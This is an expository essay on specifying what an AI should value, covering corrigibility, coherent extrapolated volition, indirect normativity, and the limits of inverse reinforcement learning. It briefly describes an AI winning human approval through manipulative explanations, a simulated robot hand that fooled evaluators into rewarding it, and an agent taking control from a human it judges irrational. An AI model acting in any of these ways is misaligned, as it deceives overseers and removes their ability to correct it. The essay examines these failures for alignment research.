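Under the scoring reading, the correct entry for a shout depends on why she expected, when she wrote the table, that she might shout. Suppose waiting is worth 0, and watering is worth +1 normally but −5 if she has just found weedkiller in the tank. Let c be the probability that a shout means weedkiller. Watering is then worth 1 − 6c on average, so the entry should be "wait" if c is above one sixth. If she shouts only because she has come to prefer a bare garden, the entry depends on whether she wanted her later self to like the garden when she wrote the table.

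Demski sees an advantage here for policy alignment. A value learner that is confident in its plan can always dismiss the humans' objections as irrational. A policy-aligned robot can be just as confident in its plan and still conclude that the humans would want it to be corrigible, that is, to let them correct it. He adds that this conclusion isn't guaranteed, because a designer who expected her later self to be easily fooled might want a robot that ignored her.

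**The row would mislead anyone who read it.** *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. A literal writer with more time might look harder at the video, but that won't help if the video would look the same whether or not the hand was holding the ball. In that case, the best entry might be to nudge the ball and see what happens.

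Messages are more dangerous. The table for a robot that reads them has a row for every possible message of a given length, including the most persuasive falsehood that would fit. A designer who literally wrote the table would have to read them all, and if a false one convinced her, she would fill in the remaining rows believing it.

The scoring reading uses the beliefs the designer had before reading the message, so the message can't change her mind. She can reason that most messages of that kind come from swindlers, and write "ignore it" in the table. A commenter on Demski's post worried that an AI could explain its plan to a human and win their approval, which would leave the AI aligned to something it could manipulate. Under Demski's formula, that approval counts only if the human, before hearing the explanation, would have wanted a robot that gave such explanations.

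**Filling in the row requires a concept that the designer lacks.** Suppose an eighteenth-century designer's robot has a powerful microscope, and one row shows bacteria on a plant's roots. Even with unlimited time to think, she couldn't work out what the bacteria do to the plant. She might find out if she also had unlimited time to experiment, but by then she would be a microbiologist, and the literal reading would be nearly the same as the improved-designer reading.

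The scoring reading uses her present probabilities, which don't include a theory of bacteria. Demski accepts that the robot's evidence may be a large stream of data, parts of which no human can understand. He suggests that the robot choose among compact descriptions of its policy, such as computer programs, instead of showing the human every row. He isn't fully satisfied with this, because a program can also be too hard for people to understand, and it isn't clear what it would mean to describe a policy faithfully in terms they can follow. The eighteenth-century designer could still approve a general rule, such as "try each treatment on one plant first", without knowing what the treatments are for.

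### Designers who disagree

If Ann and Ben write the table together, the literal reading requires them to agree on each row. Even with unlimited time, the result would depend on who speaks first, who can hold out longer, and what happens if they don't agree.

Making Ann and Ben ideally reasonable leads to the conditional fallacy again. Nicholas Southwood defines wrong acts as those forbidden by the code we would all agree to live by if we deliberated perfectly. Suikkanen objects that perfect deliberators never settle disputes by force, so they would have no reason to include a rule against it. An ideal Ann and Ben might likewise not bother to write the row for the case in which Ben tries to seize the robot.

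The ideal Ann and Ben could write that row for their actual, less reasonable selves. Southwood rejected a similar repair to his own theory because ideal people can't agree on how other people are to live. Ann and Ben don't face that obstacle, because they are only agreeing on what a robot will do.

The scoring reading needs one set of probabilities and utilities, but averaging two designers' sets can give a result that neither designer wants. Suppose watering would help ferns and kill cacti, and waiting is worth 0 to both designers.

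| | Chance of ferns | Value of watering ferns | Value of watering cacti | Expected value of watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Separate averages | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Ann and Ben both want the robot to water, but a robot that averages their beliefs and their values separately will wait. Averaging the last column for Ann and Ben instead gives +0.4, so the robot correctly waters. This is another reason not to separate beliefs from values.

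When two designers want different actions, the result of averaging their expected values depends on how much weight each person's utilities get. If watering is worth +0.4 to Ann and −0.3 to Ben, the sum favours watering. Doubling all of Ben's numbers changes his value to −0.6 and reverses the result, even though the doubled numbers describe the same preferences under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Somebody therefore has to choose the weights, because neither designer's preferences determine them.

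Even with fixed weights, disagreement about the facts affects whose wishes count most in each row. If a table maximises the weighted sum of several people's expected utilities, each person's influence on a row is proportional to the probability they gave to reaching it. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, but Ann thought a long dry spell 10% likely and Ben thought it 90% likely. In the rows for a long dry spell, Ben's wishes count nine times as much as Ann's. Both can be happy with this beforehand, because each thinks the weather will probably be the kind in which their own wishes count more.

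## Replacing the designer with a better-informed one

On the third reading of "would have written", an improved version of the designer, such as one who knows that her ferns are really cacti, supplies the entries. Philosophers developed this idea as an account of what is good for a person well before anyone applied it to AI, and they found many of its problems.

### Asking an improved self for advice

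Full-information accounts define a person's good as what that person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This differs from the simplest account, which defines it as whatever the person actually wants, because people want some things by mistake. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Loeb (1995) thinks full-information accounts combine the intuition that a person's good must have some link to what motivates them with the intuition that people's motives are better once they understand the facts.

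The accounts differ in how they improve the person. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis asked what people would want to want after imagining the options as fully as they could. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full information and no errors of reasoning.

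Railton's wording, like Michael Smith's, makes the improved person an adviser and so avoids the conditional fallacy. A LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of a fully informed filmgoer who has no desire to look up the film's start time, but would want her uninformed self to look it up. Rosati (1995) calls accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

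*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar as the goal of an AI powerful enough to affect everyone. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition. The AI would follow humanity's volition, because Yudkowsky thinks the AI's programmers deserve no more say than anyone else.

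He left many details open, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The AI models each person, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
2. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how far to trust the results. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability *spread* and self-contradiction *muddle*. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person.
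4. It looks for wishes that cohere across people, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one among 60%.
5. It acts on those wishes, but needs more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something.
6. It asks what procedure people would want in place of this one. They might choose a different procedure, or none.

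The second step changes more than people's knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, even if Fred has made no mistake about Steve.

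While writing the proposal, Yudkowsky came to worry that the rules in steps 4 and 5 would make the initial procedure too hard to replace, so he revised it to rely more on step 6. The programmers then need only a procedure good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

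A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the AI to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably agree on. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

### One person with an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky describes the process that turns a brain readout into a volition as "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea in one line:

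U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano's version replaces "an idealised process of reflection" with a definite calculation:

1. Take brain-imaging data from one person, and let H be a mathematical model of a brain that explains the data.
2. Let T be a computer with unlimited power and memory, defined as exactly as a programming language is.
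3. Let H use T for as long as H likes. H could create pleasant surroundings, simulate colleagues, or run whole simulated societies while working out what should happen.
4. Let U be whatever H finally outputs, and have the AI act to make U as high as possible.

In the discussion below his forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says that H would probably output only a number, which the AI tries to control, although people often describe H as choosing a utility function. H could simulate the AI, see how it behaves, and set the number accordingly.

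The AI has to reason about U without running this calculation, as people can. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. We can be fairly confident that H would give a low score to a world full of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as we do should be able to work that out too.

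One commenter doubted this and imagined a definition containing only a cryptographic hash of the brain data (a code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original) and an instruction to search for the data that match it. U would be the same number, but the AI could learn nothing about torture from the definition. So a goal can be perfectly precise and still give an agent no guidance. Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people have good models of one another, and use those models or ask people. The commenter didn't see what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

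*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal says how to hand the problem safely to simulated people, but not how they should solve it. In terms of the table, H is the designer of the literal reading and T supplies the unlimited time, so H's values can drift. Another commenter thought that one person could not create a whole community, keep it productive, and prevent everyone's values from changing. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

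Having an improved designer write the table assumes that one mind can take in everything relevant and still represent the original designer. It also assumes that there is reason to prefer the improved designer's opinion to the original's, and that this opinion would be the same however the improvement was carried out. Critics have disputed each assumption.

### Comparing lives from the inside

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author explain, he starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has raised children, for example, can't then experience a monk's life as a childless man would.

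The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside many others may be very different from living it, so the adviser might still judge it wrongly. The process might also drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person would go insane.

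crazy88 and the co-author reply with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, who have developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life, so none needs amnesia. However, none of them has the experience to compare all the lives either. The article suggests that this may be acceptable if the parliament only has to know enough to produce a good result. Choosing the members is another difficulty, because if most of the person's possible lives end in madness, a random selection will give the mad a majority.

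This objection hardly matters for the garden robot, because deciding whether to water a cactus doesn't require living several lives, but it matters much more for a robot that advises people on whether to have children.

Sobel also objects more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that people value things as they do partly because of the limitations that full-information accounts remove. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a similar difficulty for Christiano's H. Hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But a mind that has never been hungry may lack some of the empathy that people's ethics depend on. Whoever builds H has to decide whether to include hunger, which is an ethical choice that appears technical.

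### Whether the adviser still speaks for the designer

Rosati describes full-information accounts as lifting people out of their limited perspectives into an unlimited bird's-eye view. She doubts that a person who has gained this view can speak for the person they were before. Sobel gives an extreme case in which the fully informed person, now advising their original self, is so used to a higher level of existence that the original life seems not worth living. The adviser might then recommend death, much as people now might judge a life after severe brain damage by comparing it with the life before.

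A more mundane risk is that Christiano's H comes to favour simulated people over the original person. Christiano expects H to realise early on that its situation is hypothetical, and he says that in H's place he would change his views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations. A commenter adds that if people's real values are partly selfish, H may direct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the biological ones. H could do this without changing its basic values, because when H says "look after me", "me" refers to H and not to the original person. Railton's wording would rule this out by asking what H wants the original person to want, but the definition of U doesn't require H to answer that question.

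Yudkowsky tries to limit the damage by giving distant versions of people less power to demand things than to forbid them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it isn't much of a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He is stricter still about people who claim to know what their friends would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept Fred's answer.

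### Why improvement should give authority

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that value depends on our responses should care about improved responses. If you want to know whether a plant is a cactus, you should ask someone with good eyesight who sees it in good light, because their answer is more likely to be accurate. But on an ideal-adviser theory, the adviser's response is what makes something good. There is no independent fact for the adviser to get right, so accuracy can't be the reason for preferring an adviser who is well informed and calm to one who is ignorant or drunk.

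Sobel's examples suggest a reply. Someone who would love pineapple if he tried it may not want it now, because he is responding to a guess about how it tastes. Once he has tried it, he responds to the pineapple itself. This is a reason to correct the factual beliefs behind a desire, even if nothing is valuable apart from people's responses. It doesn't justify changing Fred's character, but Yudkowsky can say that Fred himself wants to lose his hatred.

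crazy88 and the co-author have a different answer. They say that extrapolating a person's volition is meant to help an AI find out what is valuable for that person, not to define it, so accuracy can be the reason for improving the adviser. This answers Enoch, but it makes the designer dispensable. In the discussion around the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, one participant suggests studying what causes people's desires to change as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. With a good enough theory of these causes, we might no longer need to imagine the advisers. The right entry in the table would then be the one that best promoted these things, whether or not any version of the designer would have written it.

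Yudkowsky's view is harder to reconcile with a value that exists independently of us. He thinks it unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of what matters for us to find, and says we will have to find the answer "by making the decision". If he is right, the direction in which people improve may depend on the decisions they make along the way.

### Two courses of reading

Suppose the garden robot finds slugs on the lettuces. Its designer has never thought about slugs, but she plans to read two books, one about animal minds and one about growing food. If she reads about minds first, the other book's chapter on pests strikes her as a list of cruelties, and she decides that the robot shouldn't kill slugs. If she reads about food first, she is convinced before she opens the other book that a slug's interests matter little compared with a family's dinner, and she decides that the robot should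 kill them. She learns the same facts either way and makes no mistake. The two versions of her also disagree, less sharply, about mowing long grass full of insects.

| | Kill the slugs | Mow the grass |
|---|---|---|
| After reading about minds first | −4 | −1 |
| After reading about food first | +2 | +3 |

(Doing nothing in either row is worth 0 to both.)

With more reading, the two versions might converge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the possibility that the right utility function is like a beacon visible from the top of any hill, so that people with different starting points could all find it. The paper treats this as possible but too uncertain to stake the future on. If some people settled on an approximation instead, a powerful AI that pursued it could produce a very different world from the one the right goal would produce. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether different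 reasonable starting procedures would converge. He expects that even the same Fred, given the same education, would write different AIs in different versions of history.

If the two versions don't converge, there are several ways to fill in the rows.

**Picking one version** of the designer gives a complete table, but nothing in the example favours one reading order over the other, and with ten books there would be 3,628,800 possible orders. The same version should also fill in the whole table. If the food-first version fills in the slug row and the minds-first version fills in the grass row, the robot will kill the slugs and leave the grass, which is worth −4 to one version and +2 to the other. Both versions would prefer the robot to leave the slugs and mow the grass, which is worth −1 and +3 to them respectively.

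**Averaging** with equal weights gives killing the slugs a value of −1, so the robot leaves them, and mowing a value of +1, so it mows. But if we triple the food-first version's numbers, the robot also kills the slugs. As with Ann and Ben, the tripled numbers still represent the same preferences. crazy88 and the co-author point out that comparing one person's values at different times raises the same problem as comparing different people's values.

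A parliament can avoid some of this by trading. If a coin toss settled each row, the minds-first version could expect −2.5 and the food-first version +2.5. If instead the minds-first version decides the slug row and the food-first version decides the grass row, they get −1 and +3. Both gain, however we rescale either version's numbers, but they can make this trade only if they bargain over both rows together.

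**Acting only where the two versions agree** would leave both rows without an entry, because the versions disagree about both. The robot would then do nothing, leaving the slugs alive and the grass long, as the minds-first version wanted. If the garden already had an automatic slug trap and mower, and the robot could only choose whether to switch them off, doing nothing would favour the food-first version. The rule therefore needs a default entry, and someone has to choose it. Yudkowsky's stricter standard for making things happen than for preventing them has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which actions count as making something happen and which count as preventing it.

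**Leave the choice open.** The robot could put a temporary fence around the lettuces and wait for the designer to read both books and decide. Suppose the fence costs 0.5 and keeps the slugs off until then. Let q be the probability that she will decide to kill them, and suppose she now trusts whichever version of herself she becomes and accepts the numbers in the table. The options are then worth

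- kill now: −4(1 − q) + 2q = 6q − 4
- leave the slugs: 0
- fence and wait: −0.5(1 − q) + 1.5q = 2q − 0.5.

Waiting is best if q is between 1/4 and 7/8. At q = 1/2, waiting is worth 0.5 and killing now is worth −1. Waiting is close to Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. In the table, "fence and wait" replaces the disputed entry, and the decision moves to later rows, one for each thing the designer might say.

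Which entry she would ideally have written depends on the order of the books, so her eventual answer isn't evidence of it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. When the designer decides about the slugs, she is partly deciding which of the two people to be.

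The robot can also influence that decision. If it fetches the books for her, the one it brings first may determine what she tells it to do. So the table needs an entry for which book to bring first, and her two improved versions may disagree about that too.

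## Whether the designer's behaviour reveals what the designer wants

It is hard to specify an improved designer because the actual designer's wishes may not settle which improvements to make. A more modest approach is to observe what the actual designer does and infer what she wants. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which scores each step, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. An agent could then use the inferred reward to rank tables, without anyone having to imagine the designer writing one.

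### A lookup table of the designer

Christiano asks how well this could work if we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the designer would do after any sequence of observations. I will call this her conduct table, to distinguish it from the designer's table, which lists what she would ideally have the agent do. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find, from the conduct table, "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

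The problem is easy only in that nobody has to collect data or economise on computing. Christiano thinks it is still wide open, and would be hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. It is the same problem as *ambitious value learning* with unlimited data and computing. Ambitious value learning aims to find a utility function that an AI could maximise to get better results for people than they could get for themselves.

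Although a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of the designer only lets an agent do what she would have done. To do better, the agent has to know which of her actions were mistakes, so Christiano considers modelling her errors the main part of the problem. Existing models of error are simple, and typically add random noise to what the observer sees or assume that people choose at random but favour better actions. He thinks this is good enough for driving but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, and if the brain is optimising anything, his best guess is something like reproductive success. He suspects that cognitive science will eventually show that the question wasn't well defined.

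The table also has rows for lives the designer never led. If her values depend on which book she reads first, the rows may not all reflect the same set of wants.

### Three biscuits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational person wants. They model behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a way of behaving. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

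Suppose the designer says she will eat one biscuit from a packet of three, then eats all three. At least five explanations are consistent with what she said and did.

| Explanation | How she plans | Reward for eating 0, 1, 2 or 3 | What a helper would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Picks the best option, but once the packet is open treats each biscuit as worth 3 more than it is | 0, 2, 1, −1 | One |
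| Perfect planner | Always picks the highest reward | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Three |
| Perverse planner | Always picks the lowest reward | 0, 0, 0, −1 | Anything but three |
| Indifferent planner | Does the same things whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Anything |
| Reversed temptation | Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in "temptation" | 0, −2, −1, 1 | Three |

Under "temptation", the open packet makes the four options look worth 0, 5, 7 and 8, so she eats three. The perfect planner's reward also adds a point for saying "one" beforehand, and the perverse planner's reward subtracts one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere is an even simpler explanation, because every action is then optimal and a perfect planner could eat three.

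More observations don't help. Suppose she buys a biscuit tin with a time lock. The perfect planner still fits this apparently strong evidence of temptation if buying the tin also earns a point. In general, a reward of 1 for each action the conduct table lists for her, and 0 for any other, makes all her behaviour optimal. The indifferent planner fits any behaviour with any reward, so behaviour puts no limits on the reward.

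A helper that doesn't know the reward has no safe choice either. Suppose it has two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. Picking one risks losing 2 compared with the better option, and tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that for any policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. They see the problem as a case of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

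### A utility function for every table

Every table maximises some utility function over tables, such as the one that assigns 1 to that table and 0 to all others. The garden robot that waters only wet soil therefore perfectly maximises some utility function, as does a robot that twitches forever.

Whatever table the designer writes, she can be described as maximising utility. This doesn't conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because each table counts as its own outcome and the axioms don't limit which outcome ranks first. The description is informative only if we know what she cares about, such as plants or biscuits, and treat tables that lead to the same results as equally good.

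A utility function over tables differs slightly from a reward for single actions because it can favour a specific random mixture, such as the row "water with probability 0.9". Under a reward for single actions, a perfect planner randomises only between equally good actions, so every mixture of those actions is equally good.

### Whether simplicity picks the right explanation

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and its reward. Any pair that fits can generate the designer's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs with perfect, perverse and indifferent planners need little more than a description of the behaviour and a short instruction, so in any reasonable programming language they are close to the simplest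 possible. Reversed temptation is about as simple as temptation, since it only adds two changes of sign.

The intended pair, the one people would judge reasonable, seems more complicated because it has to specify how biased the designer is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

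One objection is that the intended pair, however complicated, might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the designer eats three biscuits because of temptation, the shortest description of her behaviour may be a description of her temptation. The degenerate pairs would have to contain that description, plus a little more. A further objection is that the same argument would undermine physics, since someone could always propose that the universe began empty and that its laws simply list everything that has happened since.

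The intended pair of planner and reward has to produce both the behaviour and a measure of how far each action falls short. Unless there is a simple way to calculate that measure from the behaviour, the pair must be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because someone who only wants to predict events can use any pair that fits, while a helper has to separate the reward from its planner and maximise it.

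Even if the objection is right about the intended pair, simplicity does little to rule out the reversed pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability. If the intended pair is ten bits shorter than its reversal, it is 1,024 times as probable, and if it is ten bits longer, the reversal is 1,024 times as probable. A change of programming language can easily shift lengths by ten bits. Our choice of language would then determine whether we conclude that the designer likes her biscuits, and her behaviour gives us no basis for that choice.

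Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still allows the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude them, but you could still build a bad pair by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the perfect planner in the rest.

### Assumptions about mistakes

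People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. A forum post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions of this kind can single out a reasonable reward.

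One possible test assumes that the option the designer says she will choose, before she can see any biscuits, is the one with the highest reward. Of the five explanations in the table, only temptation passes. But she might have said "one" because she was embarrassed to say "three", in which case she would have been happy with three. Her later apologies and promises don't settle the matter, because they are also rows in her conduct table. To treat them as evidence of what she wants, we need an assumption about when she is sincere.

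Another approach, taken by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, is to model people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again. Their system can infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. This works to the extent that people fail in the way the model assumes.

The choice of assumption matters even more when the agent can influence the designer. A complete conduct table includes rows where someone has drugged her or misled her with advertising. If the agent assumes she is rational in those rows, it can manipulate her into pursuing something easy to provide and count the result as a success. If it assumes her judgment has failed there, the same behaviour is evidence of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent that is sure she is irrational has a reason to take control from her, so a good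 account of her mistakes wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

### Looking inside the designer

How the designer reaches her decisions might reveal what she wants, but the conduct table leaves this out. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his manner that he has the tens, and call to flatter him by letting him win.

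For this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites, but an observer could tell them apart by reading Alice's program. This would work if one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half. The two versions would also act differently on other hands, though interpreting those hands requires assumptions too.

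This reply fits the earlier point that a table doesn't fully describe an agent. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and human brains have no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Such a rule would contain normative assumptions, though perhaps fewer or more plausible ones than we need to infer these from behaviour alone.

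### How much behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Most researchers avoid the theorem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much of the reward an observer can then recover. If the designer always acts optimally, her behaviour reveals which tables are best but usually not how the others rank. Suppose instead that she is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that she takes action a with probability proportional to

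exp(β Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Now her behaviour reveals the ranking of all the tables in that environment, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. So someone who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more than someone who makes none.

Even then, the exact reward remains unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, an observer can recover the reward only up to a "potential", which credits the designer for entering a state and charges her for leaving it. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s and future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the change to the reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run these changes add up to

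Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0),

because everything except the starting state cancels. The total is the same whatever she does, so it can't affect her choices.

Designers who want different things can behave identically, which is harmless while the environment stays the same but can cause trouble when it changes. Suppose watering a sick plant saves it half the time and rots it half the time, and waiting is worth 0. One designer values saving the plant at +4 and rotting it at −2. Another, who wants compost, values saving it at −2 and rotting it at +4. Watering is worth 1 on average to each of them, so both water the plant. In a garden with better drainage, where watering saves the plant 90% of the time, it is worth 3.4 to the first designer and −1.4 to the second. Either designer's behaviour in the old garden is therefore not enough to determine whether a robot that learned from it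 should water in the new one.

Observing the designer in both gardens would distinguish these rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing sufficiently different environments can guarantee that what an observer learns will carry over to new environments, even if the exact reward stays unknown. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who treat the planner as unknown too.

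Recent work finds further limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an agent might do when conditions change, given uncertainty about how the agent thinks the world works. Agents with different beliefs can make the same choices, as with the designers who disagreed about orchids. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to games, where watching players follow one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover even a reward that gives the right best responses.

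### What a wrong model of error costs

These results assume that the observer has the right planner. Suppose the designer eats three biscuits on nine evenings out of ten and stops at one on the tenth. An observer using a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer that three biscuits are worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to her than one. If the temptation explanation is true, three biscuits are worth 3 less to her than one, and more evenings like these would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

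*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a common model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, can explain any behaviour that gives every action some probability. A good fit therefore doesn't show that people really choose this way. If they don't, the model still yields a definite reward, but it may not be theirs.

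*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all tables the same way. The ordinary numerical distance would be misleading, because doubling a reward changes its numbers without changing the ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same numbers but opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate call a model robust, within a given margin, if the reward it infers is always within that margin of the true one when the behaviour comes from a different planner.

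They find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that slightly wrong assumptions about how people discount the future, or about how actions affect the environment, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the designer's discount factor is 0.99 a day, and she is indifferent between 1 unit of reward today and a pear harvest in 100 days. The harvest must be worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to her when it arrives. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer that it is worth 1/0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 169, and a robot using that figure could sacrifice almost anything else in the garden for pears.

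Behavioural research also suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes people better than the constant discount factor that most of these models assume. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more accurate. But they don't expect any realistic model to be completely accurate, so the practical question is how accurate it has to be for a given use.

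### Copying the conduct table

An agent could avoid inferring a reward by using the designer's conduct table as its own. Suppose she looks after the garden herself, waters dry soil nine times out of ten, and waters wet soil by mistake one time in ten. A robot that copies her exactly has an expected utility of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 each morning, or 0.8 over two mornings, compared with 1 for the best table. It also repeats her mistakes, which she would never have written into a table for it.

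Copying her still has an advantage over maximising a wrongly inferred reward. A robot that inferred the opposite of her reward would water only wet soil and get −1. Copying her ordinary mistakes may well be preferable to maximising a reward that might be the opposite of hers.

The robot could try to remove the mistakes by always doing what she usually does. This works in the garden, where her mistakes are rare and random, and raises the robot's expected utility to 1. With the biscuits it makes things worse, because she usually eats three. The robot needs to distinguish the rows that record what she wants from those that record her lapses, but the conduct table doesn't mark which are which. Christiano's indirect normativity leaves that sorting to a simulated person with time to reflect, but anyone who wants to read the designer's table directly from her behaviour must supply the distinction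 themselves.

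## How much the designer is supposed to know when writing

The designer's table depends on what she knew when she wrote it, as well as on what she wanted. The earlier examples depended on facts about the world, such as whether a flower bed held ferns or cacti. Mathematical facts raise a separate problem, because with unlimited time she could work out every one without further evidence. A real designer has done only some of the calculations, and her uncertainty about the results of the others is called logical uncertainty.

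### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

Let r be the designer's probability that the digit is even, and suppose Omega makes its forecast by reading the finished table. Writing "pay" in the row for "even, and Omega asks for $100" is then worth

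10,000(1 − r) − 100r dollars,

and writing "refuse" is worth nothing.

| When the designer writes | r | Value of "pay" | What she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calculating the digit | 1/2 | $4,950 | pay |
| After finding that it is even | 1 | −$100 | refuse |
| After finding that it is odd | 0 | $10,000 | pay |
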